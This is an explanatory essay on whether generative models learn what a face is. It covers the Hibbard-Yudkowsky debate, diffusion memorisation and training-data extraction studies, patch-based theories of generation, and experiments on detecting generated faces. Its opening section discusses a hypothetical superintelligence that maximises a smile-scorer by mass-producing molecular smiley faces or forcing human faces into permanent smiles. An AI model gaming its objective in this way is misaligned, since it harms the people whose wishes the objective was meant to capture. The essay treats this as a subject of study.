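# Do generative models learn what a face is or only how faces look, and how can we tell?

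## What is the dispute about generated faces, and what would show that a model has the concept of a face?

Generative models, or generators, are computer programs that learn from many examples, such as photographs or text, and then produce new examples of the same kind. Faces became the best-known product of image generators. In 2019, the website thispersondoesnotexist.com began showing visitors photographic portraits of people who had never lived.

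Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what generated portraits show. Some take them as evidence that machine learning can acquire a complicated human concept from examples alone, and perhaps human values too. Others suspect surface imitation, where the output looks like a member of a category but breaks constraints that real members obey, or fails outside familiar cases. On this view, the model has not learned the underlying structure, meaning the facts that make faces look as they do, such as the shape of a head or the position of a lamp. The dispute began before these portraits existed, with a disagreement about smiles.

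### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Grace

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published an article called "Super-intelligent machines". He wanted to give intelligent machines emotions, above all love for human beings, instead of constraining them with laws. In the key passage, which Yudkowsky (2006) quotes at length in *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. In today's vocabulary, the simple machine is a scorer, a model that takes an example and returns a number for how well it fits a category or goal. The complex machine acts to raise that number.

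Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, singled out this plan in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether the recogniser would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human being. If it did, a superintelligence wired to it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard thought this absurd. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, recognisers of human expressions will be more accurate than people are, and no smiley face will fool them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky contradicts himself by describing a machine that is intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

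*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that telling two pictures apart is easy, since it only takes noticing that the pixels differ, but that deciding which one belongs in the category "smile" is a different problem, because nothing in the pixels gives the answer. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an old story that he could never trace to a source and that may be untrue. Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorts 100 further photographs without a mistake. But when the Pentagon tests it on other photographs, it does no better than chance. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy skies from sunny ones, because in the researchers' photographs the tanks appeared under cloudy skies and the empty forest under sunny ones.

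The story rests on a counting argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A concept, in the thinnest sense, sorts these images into members and non-members, and there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to do that. Labelled photographs eliminate only the sortings that disagree with them. Any training set of realistic size leaves an enormous number of sortings, including one that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and one that does not. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to settle on some patterns over others.

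The argument shows that the data alone do not determine the concept, but not that a network will learn a bad one. The same argument applies to a child learning the word "smile" from a few dozen cases, and children still learn it. Later in the same correspondence, Hibbard made the related complaint that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on examples that "fail trivially". Which inductive biases large neural networks have is an empirical question, and in 2008 nobody had much evidence on it.

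Yudkowsky's post allows that the machine's output could be realistic. Alongside the molecular smiley, he mentions "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face", which people would also refuse to count as a smile once they saw what the machine was doing. So realism by itself does not refute him. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that Hibbard might teach the machine exactly the set of expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. The machine would behave well while it was weak and could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once powerful enough, it would wire human faces into permanent smiles and copy them. In this case the machine has the right concept of a smile, and the mistake was making smiles the goal.

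Hibbard's revised plan, from 2004, uses two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and keeps updating based on the agreement of the humans it currently recognises. The second learns behaviour from the happiness that the first recognises. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the earlier plan, because a machine could then mass-produce things that resemble people saying yes. He returned to the smiley faces in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a paper for a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence.

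Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2009, that value is fragile: if a description of what people want leaves out one component, such as boredom, the best future by that description might be a single pleasant moment repeated for ever. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human faces could be called fragile on the same grounds, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet trained models do not make that kind of mistake. She reports that almost none of the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com were blatantly misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. Leaving out a whole component is the kind of mistake people make when working from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or an adult lists human values without boredom. A model that learns from a mass of data makes smaller errors.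 Whether the same holds for values, as Grace goes on to argue, is a separate question.

This is suggestive but thin evidence about faces. Grace printed eight sample portraits, which she says she did not select. Eight portraits without defects would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above roughly 31 per cent. Her wider impression of the site is stronger evidence, but it is informal and covers only gross defects. Her carefully worded claim that deep learning "can learn what faces look like better than you can" is also compatible with the view that the models have learned only how faces look.

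### How the models learn

Grace names the website but not the model behind it. The site is widely known for running StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) from the chip maker Nvidia. In *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, Shirvani (2026) describes GANs as one of several families of models and credits diffusion models with the later advances in quality. How these systems learn affects what we can conclude from their output.

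A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. Training alternates between them. One step adjusts $D$ so that real photographs get higher numbers and generated images lower ones; the next adjusts $G$ so that its images get higher numbers from $D$. In the original formulation both networks work on a single quantity,

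$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $x$ ranges over the training photographs. The generator never receives a photograph. Everything it picks up about faces reaches it through the discriminator's numbers.

Diffusion models don't use the contest. During training, the software adds a random amount of noise to a photograph and has the network estimate that noise. The network is penalized by the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise. When the noise is heavy, the network can recover only the coarse layout of a face, but when it is light, the network has to get eyelashes and skin right. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time until a picture remains. In text-to-image systems, the network also receives a written description.

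A language model does something similar with text. It reads a passage piece by piece (the pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Training raises the probability of the token that really came next. The probability of a whole passage is then a product,

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. Shirvani gives the same formula for models that build images one pixel at a time. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

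These training procedures include no explicit description of skulls, lenses or lamps. They only push the model towards its training distribution, the range of examples it learned from and their relative frequencies, so it is reasonable to suspect that the model imitates surfaces. It is also reasonable to reply that a face's appearance depends on the skull and the lighting, and that a network with limited capacity may do better by representing head shape and light direction than by storing the look of every combination. Either outcome is compatible with the training objective.

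It also matters whether the model is a generator or a scorer. A generator draws typical examples. A scorer only rates the images it is given, so getting images out of it requires a search for ones it rates highly. The results can differ greatly from a generator's, even if both models have learned the same probabilities perfectly. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a generator that has learned this exactly will produce about 60 heads in each sequence of 100 tosses. A search for the sequence with the highest probability will return 100 heads, which fewer than one run in $10^{22}$ would produce.

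Hibbard's recogniser assigns scores, and Yudkowsky's smiley faces are what a powerful search for the highest score might find. Grace's portraits are samples from a generator, not the results of such a search, so her evidence does not directly address the worry about smiley faces. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made much the same objection.

A GAN does contain a scorer, the discriminator, but an odd one. The best possible discriminator returns

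$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

the share of real photographs among all the images of that sort, real and generated, that come its way. If the generator ever matched the photographs perfectly, this would equal one half for every face, and the discriminator would have nothing left to say about what makes one good. About images that neither the camera nor the generator produces, the formula gives no answer at all. The nearest modern relative of Hibbard's recogniser is the reward model, a scorer that developers train on human judgements and then use to tune a language model.

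### Six tests

Two people could agree on every fact about StyleGAN and still disagree on whether it "has the concept" of a face, because they mean different things by the phrase. Psychology is of limited help because its shared definition is minimal. According to Medin and Rips in *Concepts and Categories*, cognitive scientists generally agree that a concept is a mental representation that picks out a category, and that membership in the category follows law-like regularities. Beyond that, they write, "the concept CONCEPT is up for grabs". Even this definition combines picking out members, which is what a scorer does, with regularities that belong to the underlying structure.

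The practical approach is to give "having the concept" an operational meaning by deciding in advance which observations would count, and then to make those observations. This works better for faces than for happiness. In *Unnatural Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguishes categories that people draw to make predictions from categories whose boundaries depend on what people value. In his example, one poison destroys a kidney and another destroys nearly all of the brain while the body goes on breathing. People call only the second fatal because they care more about brains than kidneys. No experiment can settle such a case until people agree on what matters. Whether a portrait has its nose in the right place depends little on what people value, so a test on faces can have an answer key.

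Six tests cover most of what the disputants seem to have in mind.

1. *Copying.* The model makes new faces and does not reproduce its training photographs. For a given portrait, one looks for the closest photograph in the training set and checks whether it shows the same person.
2. *Statistical match.* Taken together, the generated faces have the same features in the same proportions as real ones. If one photograph in five shows glasses, about one generated portrait in five should too. The general method is a two-sample test: train a classifier to separate real from generated images, then try it on new ones. Accuracy above chance shows that the two distributions differ.
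3. *Anatomy and optics.* Each face obeys the constraints that bodies and light impose. A lamp in front of a sitter shows up in both eyes, and the two reflections have to agree on where it stands.
4. *Internal structure.* The model holds variables for structure and uses them. A probe, a small model trained to read a property from another model's internal activations, might recover how far the nose stands out from the cheeks. An intervention then changes those activations, and the nose in the picture should change to match, along with its shadow.
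5. *Unfamiliar cases.* The model copes with faces outside its training distribution. One that has learned from portraits taken at eye level has to produce a face seen from below the chin.
6. *Search for the extreme.* The concept survives optimisation. A program hunts through possible images for the one that a face scorer rates highest, and a person checks whether the winner is a face.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another, as three imaginary programs show. The first stores a million portrait photographs and displays one at random. Because its pictures are real photographs, they match the statistics of real portraits and obey anatomy and optics. But the program copies everything, has no variable for the shape of a head, and cannot show a view that no photographer took. The second prints random coloured dots, so it copies nothing but also produces no faces. The third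 is a video-game engine with a carefully modelled digital head. It has explicit variables for bone and light, uses them, and renders the head correctly from below the chin, but the skin looks like plastic and a classifier would easily tell its pictures from photographs.

If generated faces had exactly the same distribution as real photographs, impossible reflections would be equally rare in both. But no experiment establishes a perfect match. When a classifier fails to tell the two sets apart, it may only be because the classifier was weak or the sample small. The test can miss a fault that appears in one portrait in a thousand, or one that shows only when two small patches of the image are compared. Nor does obeying the laws of optics imply a matching distribution, since a generator could do so while making only flawless images of young adults facing the camera, which match no real population.

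A probe can recover depth from a model's activations even if the generator never uses depth, because depth is easy to work out from the shading that the activations encode. The intervention is needed to test whether the generator uses depth. Even if it succeeds on ordinary portraits, it doesn't show what happens to the same variable when the head turns further than any head in the training set.

A model can also succeed on new images from the collection it was trained on and fail on images from elsewhere. The standard illustration is the tank story, in which a classifier was right on all 100 new photographs from the same collection but did no better than chance on photographs from other sources. Searching for the image that a model scores highest is a harsher test. People test only the unfamiliar cases they can think of, while an optimiser searches the whole space of images, nearly all of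 which are unlike anything a camera or a tester has produced. It stops wherever the score is highest, even if the model is wrong to score that image highly. A generator's ordinary samples can still be excellent, because sampling seldom produces such images.

The same point applies to people, as in Grace's example of a child with a crayon. The child draws a face without a nose, and so does badly as a generator, but would notice at once if the nose were painted out of a photograph of its mother.

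## Do face generators copy and patch together their training photographs?

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from a finite collection of photographs. In theory, a network that did this as well as possible would generate only copies of those photographs. Real generators do produce new faces, so something must keep them from reaching that optimum. How much we can learn from the new faces depends partly on what that is.

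### Why perfect training would yield only copies

Suppose a training set contains the images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and someone adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to one of them, which gives a noisy image $x$. The denoiser has to estimate the original. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average of all the training images, each weighted by the probability that it is the one under the noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives the formula:

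$$D(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-|x - x_i|^2 / 2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-|x - x_j|^2 / 2\sigma^2)}.$$

Training images close to $x$ get more weight, and the less noise there is, the more steeply the weight falls with distance.

In a simple case, the training set has two one-pixel images, one black ($-1$) and one white ($+1$), and the formula reduces to $D(x) = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. If the noisy pixel is 0.5 and $\sigma = 1$, the white image gets 73 per cent of the weight and the black one 27 per cent, so the best estimate is 0.46, a light grey that matches neither image. If $\sigma = 0.3$ instead, the black image's share drops to about one part in 67,000 and the estimate is almost exactly 1.

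Generation runs from heavy noise to light, so the pixel starts as a grey between the two training images and ends as one of them. The same happens with full photographs. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in which the closer the emerging picture is to one training photograph, the more weight that photograph gets, and the more the next step moves the picture towards it. They conclude that any originality in a diffusion model has to come from its failure to achieve its training objective.

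Developers want the denoiser that is optimal for faces in general, which averages over every face a camera might photograph. The training photographs are only a sample of those faces. The question is whether a real network ends up closer to this denoiser or to the one that is optimal for the training set.

### How often real systems copy

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model trained on 160 million pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in the training set and generated 500 images from each, for a total of 175 million. If a model is composing something new, different starting noise should give different pictures. So they flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical, and compared the flagged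 images with the training set. They found 94 near-copies by pixel distance, and inspecting candidates by eye brought their total to 109. In 58 per cent of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person.

That is about one caption in 3,200, from a set chosen because it was likely to produce copies. Imagen, a larger model from Google, copied more often. The same method recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training set. It also recovered three of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once in that set, but none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion's. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

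Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying only modestly. Nasr and colleagues also trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and recovered 1,280 training images from about a million samples. When they removed near-duplicates and retrained, they still recovered 986. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some systems still reproduced pictures largely intact after their developers had removed duplicates.

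GANs copied less than diffusion models in these tests. Nasr and colleagues recovered 150 CIFAR-10 training images from about a million samples of a version of StyleGAN, and 301 from about as many samples of a diffusion model with the same score on the usual measure of image quality. The difference makes sense, since a GAN's generator never receives a photograph. It is relevant to Grace's portraits, which probably came from a StyleGAN.

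All these counts depend on what one calls a copy. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable Obama, but they did not count the picture because it was not close to any single training picture. That definition is too narrow for questions about privacy or whether a portrait shows a real person. It can also be too loose, because two pictures of plain blue sky are nearly identical in pixels even if neither is a copy of the other. The method also needs a lot of inside information. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction work relied on aids such as known captions, access to the training set or several specially trained models.

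Extraction proves that copying happens, but it can't show that the rest of the output is original. Nasr and colleagues say that if their attacks had failed, that might have refuted the idea that models copy and interpolate between training examples. Because the attacks succeeded, they consider the question open.

### Two networks, separate photographs, the same face

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They removed duplicates from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and drew two sets from it with no photograph in common. They trained one network on each set, had both generate images from the same noise, and compared the images.

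With up to 100 photographs per set, each network reproduced its own training photographs, so the two outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, the faces still resembled particular training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the photographs in either set. The networks also no longer did better on their own training photographs than on unfamiliar ones, at every level of noise.

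The best evidence against plain copying is that two networks trained on separate sets of photographs produced almost the same faces. A face that both networks produce can hardly be a stored picture from either set. The result also bears on Yudkowsky's counting argument, because the networks' inductive bias must be strong enough to settle most of what the photographs leave open.

But the two networks could agree and still be wrong, because they have the same design and training procedure and may share the same errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish a model's variance, which is how much it depends on the particular training sample, from its bias, which is the error that remains however large the sample is. Their experiment shows that the variance almost disappears, but they warn that good-looking faces do not guarantee a low bias.

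The researchers also examined the shared bias. In effect, the network breaks each noisy picture into wave-like patterns that follow its contours and fill its smooth areas, then keeps the strong patterns and shrinks the weak ones. This works very well for photographs. But networks trained on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better still partly used the wave-like ones. The bias is therefore a general tendency in how these networks process pictures and is not specific to faces.

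### Why new faces come before copies

The experiment with separate sets doesn't explain why networks generate new faces when many have enough capacity to store their training photographs. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) traced what happens during training. They converted CelebA portraits to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images and trained on sets of 128 to 32,768 of them. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

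In the main network tested, the quality of the faces levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph, or around 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and nearly ten million for 32,768. A developer who trains on a large collection and stops once the faces look good will stop long before copying begins.

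A larger collection delays copying, and not only because each photograph appears less often in training. When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole collection in every training step, the delay still grew in proportion to the number of photographs.

The two one-pixel images illustrate their explanation. The curve $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ rises gently from black to white at $\sigma = 1$, but almost vertically at $\sigma = 0.3$. When the noise is light, the ideal denoiser for thousands of photographs has many such abrupt changes, and their locations depend on which photographs are in the collection. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and abrupt changes much later. The smooth part is close to the ideal denoiser for all faces, so for a long time the network approximates that denoiser. It fits the abrupt changes that lead to copies only after much more training.

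The experiments used small images, networks of 1 to 16 million parameters, which are far smaller than commercial systems, and a simpler training algorithm than most developers use. The main finding has still held up. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a second group (Favero and colleagues) independently found that the point at which copying begins scales with the size of the dataset. The review also describes rival or additional causes, such as large learning rates and a bias in the training objective. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) places the risk of copying at intermediate noise levels and proposes that developers control the model's behaviour there.

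Researchers have not settled on one account. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) even calls it unresolved whether diffusion models "truly generalise at all". That is fair if generalising means getting the distribution of faces right, but it seems too strong if it means producing faces that don't depend on the particular training photographs, because the experiment with separate sets shows that models can do this.

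### Mosaics of patches

A generated picture can differ from every training photograph and still consist of pieces of them. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) notes that most methods for detecting copies look for a generated image that closely matches one training image. These methods would miss a collage of pieces from several photographs.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out what kind of collage to expect from convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. These networks have a property called locality, which means that the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. They are also equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies.

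They then asked for the best denoiser that has these two properties. The answer looks much like the ideal denoiser, except that each pixel gets its own average. For the pixel at position $p$,

$$D(x)_p = \sum_{\varphi} w_{\varphi}\, \varphi_0, \qquad w_{\varphi} \propto \exp(-|x_{(p)} - \varphi|^2 / 2\sigma^2),$$

where $x_{(p)}$ is the patch of the noisy image around that pixel, $\varphi$ runs over every patch of the same size anywhere in the training photographs, and $\varphi_0$ is the colour at the patch's centre. The feedback loop that would pull a whole picture towards one photograph now works patch by patch. One cheek can come from one photograph and the other cheek from another. The only requirement is that overlapping patches fit together.

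Their simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. The ideal denoiser can only reproduce these two. A denoiser restricted to three-by-three-pixel patches can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. It can produce an image with a black left half and a white right half, for example, but not a lone white dot on black. The number of possible images grows exponentially with image size, so two training images are enough to generate a huge number of new ones.

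To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their equations and to trained convolutional networks, and compared the finished pictures. On CelebA faces 32 pixels on a side, the median agreement ($r^2$, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.96 for one common type of network, a ResNet, and 0.90 for another, a U-Net. On three other image collections it was around 0.9. The equations predicted individual pictures, which is much harder than predicting average behaviour. They involve no training, but the researchers did adjust the patch size at each stage to match the trained networks. The patches start large, when the picture is mostly noise, and shrink as details appear.

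For faces, the theory predicted the U-Net's output better when each patch had to keep its position from a training photograph than when patches could come from anywhere. A U-Net can use the whole image, including its edges, to work out where each pixel lies. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that it does so for CelebA because eyes, noses and mouths occupy similar positions throughout the collection. A collage of such photographs will tend to have its eyes and mouth in the right places, even if nothing in the network represents how a face is built.

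The theory also explains a well-known defect of generated images, extra fingers and limbs. When Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on small pictures of clothing, the networks sometimes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the equations produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a vague streak becomes a trouser leg depends only on the few pixels around it, regardless of how many legs are already there. Kamb and Ganguli extend this explanation to fingers, which is plausible, but they demonstrated it only on clothes.

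### Where the pieces start to coordinate

In a report on the theory, Quanta Magazine (2025) attributed the creativity of diffusion models to their architecture. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the cause is the photographs. In most photographs, a pixel can be predicted far better from its neighbours than from distant pixels, so even a simple linear denoiser with no convolutional design relies on neighbours. On specialised collections, this pattern of reliance changes drastically to follow whatever correlations the data contain. They used this finding to build an equation-based denoiser that predicts trained networks better than earlier ones did.

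If locality came only from the network's design, a convolutional generator would build collages whatever its training data. If it comes from the data, a generator trained on centred portraits could learn correlations between distant regions, since the colour of one eye is a good guide to the colour of the other. These would still be correlations between pixels, but the generator would be doing more than patching together pieces of its training photographs.

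Most modern generators also have self-attention, which lets the calculation for one part of an image draw on every other part. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their unchanged equations to a CIFAR-10 network with self-attention, the median agreement fell to 0.77. The ideal denoiser, which can only copy, reached 0.48 on the same images, so even a clearly wrong theory can score almost half on this measure. In the largest group of pictures, the network's output strongly resembled the predicted collage but contained a coherent object where the collage had only a jumble. Often the network had separated a foreground object from the background and smoothed the background.

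*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a convolutional network that ends in one self-attention layer. The analysis suggests that this layer should arrange local features consistently across the whole picture, and tests on a dataset built for the purpose confirmed this. The result is only a small step towards explaining commercial generators.

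Long-range attention may matter less than this suggests. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still makes coherent, high-quality pictures when each self-attention layer can reach only a window of 13 by 13 positions. Even then, the model does more than piece together small patches, because each position in its compressed version of the image stands for a block of pixels, and information can travel further with every layer.

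In a talk abstract, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb reports that the patch theory also predicts what more powerful diffusion models do early in their training. These models may therefore begin by making collages and learn to coordinate distant parts later. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when patches are enough. It relates the failure of a purely local denoiser to how much the rest of the image still reveals about a pixel once its surroundings are known. If the rest reveals nothing, a local denoiser loses nothing. That is probably close to true for a patch of forehead, but far from true for the second of two matching earrings, because the first shows what it should look like.

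### What a new face is evidence of

A system needs very little to produce new images. The two-image example shows this, and *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result with real pictures. Its patch-based formula generates variations on a single image without any training, and their quality is similar to or better than that of images from earlier diffusion models that had to be trained for the task. A portrait of someone who never existed is therefore evidence that the generator didn't reproduce a stored photograph, but hardly any evidence that it grasps what a face is.

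The agreement between networks trained on separate photographs rules out dependence on particular photographs, but it too leaves open whether the networks copy patches. Two collections of 100,000 portraits will contain almost interchangeable patches of skin, eyelid and hair, so two networks that assembled faces from patches could well produce nearly the same face from the same noise.

The patch theory also doesn't show that today's generators merely assemble collages. Its close fit is limited to images 32 pixels wide or smaller and to networks without attention, and its equations have little bearing on a GAN such as StyleGAN. With an agreement of 0.77, it leaves a good deal in the pictures unexplained, including much of what makes them look like objects.

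The two explanations predict different mistakes. If a generator patches together photographs, each eye should look right, but whether the two eyes match in colour, gaze direction and reflections should depend partly on chance. A generator that represents a head and a light source should make such pairs match, however far apart they are in the picture.

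## Can people or trained classifiers tell generated faces from real ones?

People's ability to tell generated faces from real ones varies widely between experiments. Classifiers trained for the task almost always succeed, even on pictures so degraded that a person could hardly tell they showed a face.

### How well people do

In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Nightingale and Farid asked people to tell photographs of real faces from faces made with StyleGAN2, a successor to StyleGAN. *What you see is not what you get anymore*, which reviews this work, reports that 315 people without training were right 48.2 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. In a further experiment, 219 people first saw examples of typical flaws and were right 59 per cent of the time.

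In 2023 Miller and colleagues reported that viewers judged some generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than photographs of real people. They called this "AI hyperrealism". According to *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, their explanation is that viewers are misled because generated faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones.

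Those faces came from GANs. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on diffusion models. Between February and June 2024, 37,568 visitors to the experiment's website made about 540,000 judgements on 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They correctly classified 76 per cent of the generated images and 74 per cent of the photographs. For close-up portraits, these figures fell to 72.7 and 71.1 per cent. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72 per cent after a one-second look to 82 per cent after twenty seconds.

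Kamali and colleagues chose the 450 images from more than 3,000 because they looked convincing. To measure the effect of this selection, they used the prompts behind 39 of them to generate 482 more images without filtering them. Viewers found 84 per cent of the unfiltered images easier to detect than the chosen ones. The averages also leave out 72 images that viewers almost always got right. Both decisions make people's measured accuracy lower than it would be on a generator's ordinary output.

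Results for newer generators disagree. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 adults to judge 20 portraits each, from a pool that mixed photographs with images from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both available in July 2025. Two thirds of the pool was generated. Mean accuracy was 85.2 per cent, well above the 67 per cent that always answering "AI" would have scored if each set of 20 had the same proportions as the pool. But in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, which also used ChatGPT, participants correctly identified only 20 per cent of the generated faces and 62 per cent of the photographs.

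Smaller studies have found results in between. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) collected 120 images chosen to be difficult, with Midjourney as the generator, and 165 users averaged 54 per cent accuracy. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 young adults 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly for 2.75 seconds each, and the participants performed significantly above chance.

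I don't think these results give a single accuracy figure for people, because the scores depend on who selected the images, how the prompts were written and how long viewers looked. The scores are also weak evidence about what a generator has learned, since viewers may overlook an impossible reflection or answer correctly by relying on surface cues. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the cues associated with higher accuracy included skin texture and a painting-like look, which have little to do with the shape of a head.

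### What a classifier's accuracy proves

A classifier can study a hundred thousand faces, and its accuracy in a two-sample test has an exact meaning. Suppose that half of the test images are real, and let $A$ be the set of all images that the classifier calls real. It is right about a photograph that falls inside $A$ and about a generated image that falls outside, so its accuracy is

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{real}}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - P_{\text{gen}}(A)\bigr), \quad\text{which gives}\quad P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{gen}}(A) = 2a - 1.$$

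The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of images. For the set that the classifier labels as generated, this difference is $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, so the distance is at least that large. The distance is also the smallest share of the generated faces that you would have to replace to make the two distributions match. At 100 per cent accuracy, the distributions don't overlap. At 50 per cent, the lower bound is zero, which doesn't prove that they match.

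The bound also applies to human judges. In the ChatGPT experiment, participants called 62 per cent of the photographs and 80 per cent of the generated faces real. They picked up on a difference between the two sets but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their answers would give 59 per cent accuracy, which implies a distance of at least 18 per cent for the kinds of image in that experiment.

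### How much of the face can go

Classifiers have long been able to separate generated faces from photographs at full resolution. The usual explanation is that generators leave faint, regular patterns in the pixels that are unrelated to faces. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) asked whether the difference would disappear once they removed such detail.

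They used the 70,000 portraits in Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a standard collection of photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. They compared these with 70,000 faces from each of three generators trained on the collection: StyleGAN2; VD VAE, which learns to compress images into codes and makes new images from random codes; and a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image. They then degraded the real and generated images in the same way and trained classifiers from scratch for each kind of degradation. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy in each case.

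| What the classifier received | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Image shrunk to 16 × 16 | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Image shrunk to 4 × 4 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Image shrunk to one pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Central 4 × 4 pixels only | 96.3% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Heavy blur (σ = 20) | 74.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
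| Very heavy blur (σ = 40) | 63.0% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Outlines only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Map of facial regions | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Eye region only | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The landmarks are points along the jaw, brows, eyes, nose and mouth. Their positions leave out skin, hair and colour, yet a classifier can tell StyleGAN2's landmarks from those of photographs 78.3 per cent of the time. At least 56.6 per cent of StyleGAN2's faces would therefore have to change before their landmarks could have the same distribution as those of the photographs ($2 \times 0.783 - 1 = 0.566$). The minimum is 53 per cent for VD VAE and 50 per cent for the latent diffusion model. The full images must differ at least as much, because any rule that sorts landmarks can also sort the images they came from.

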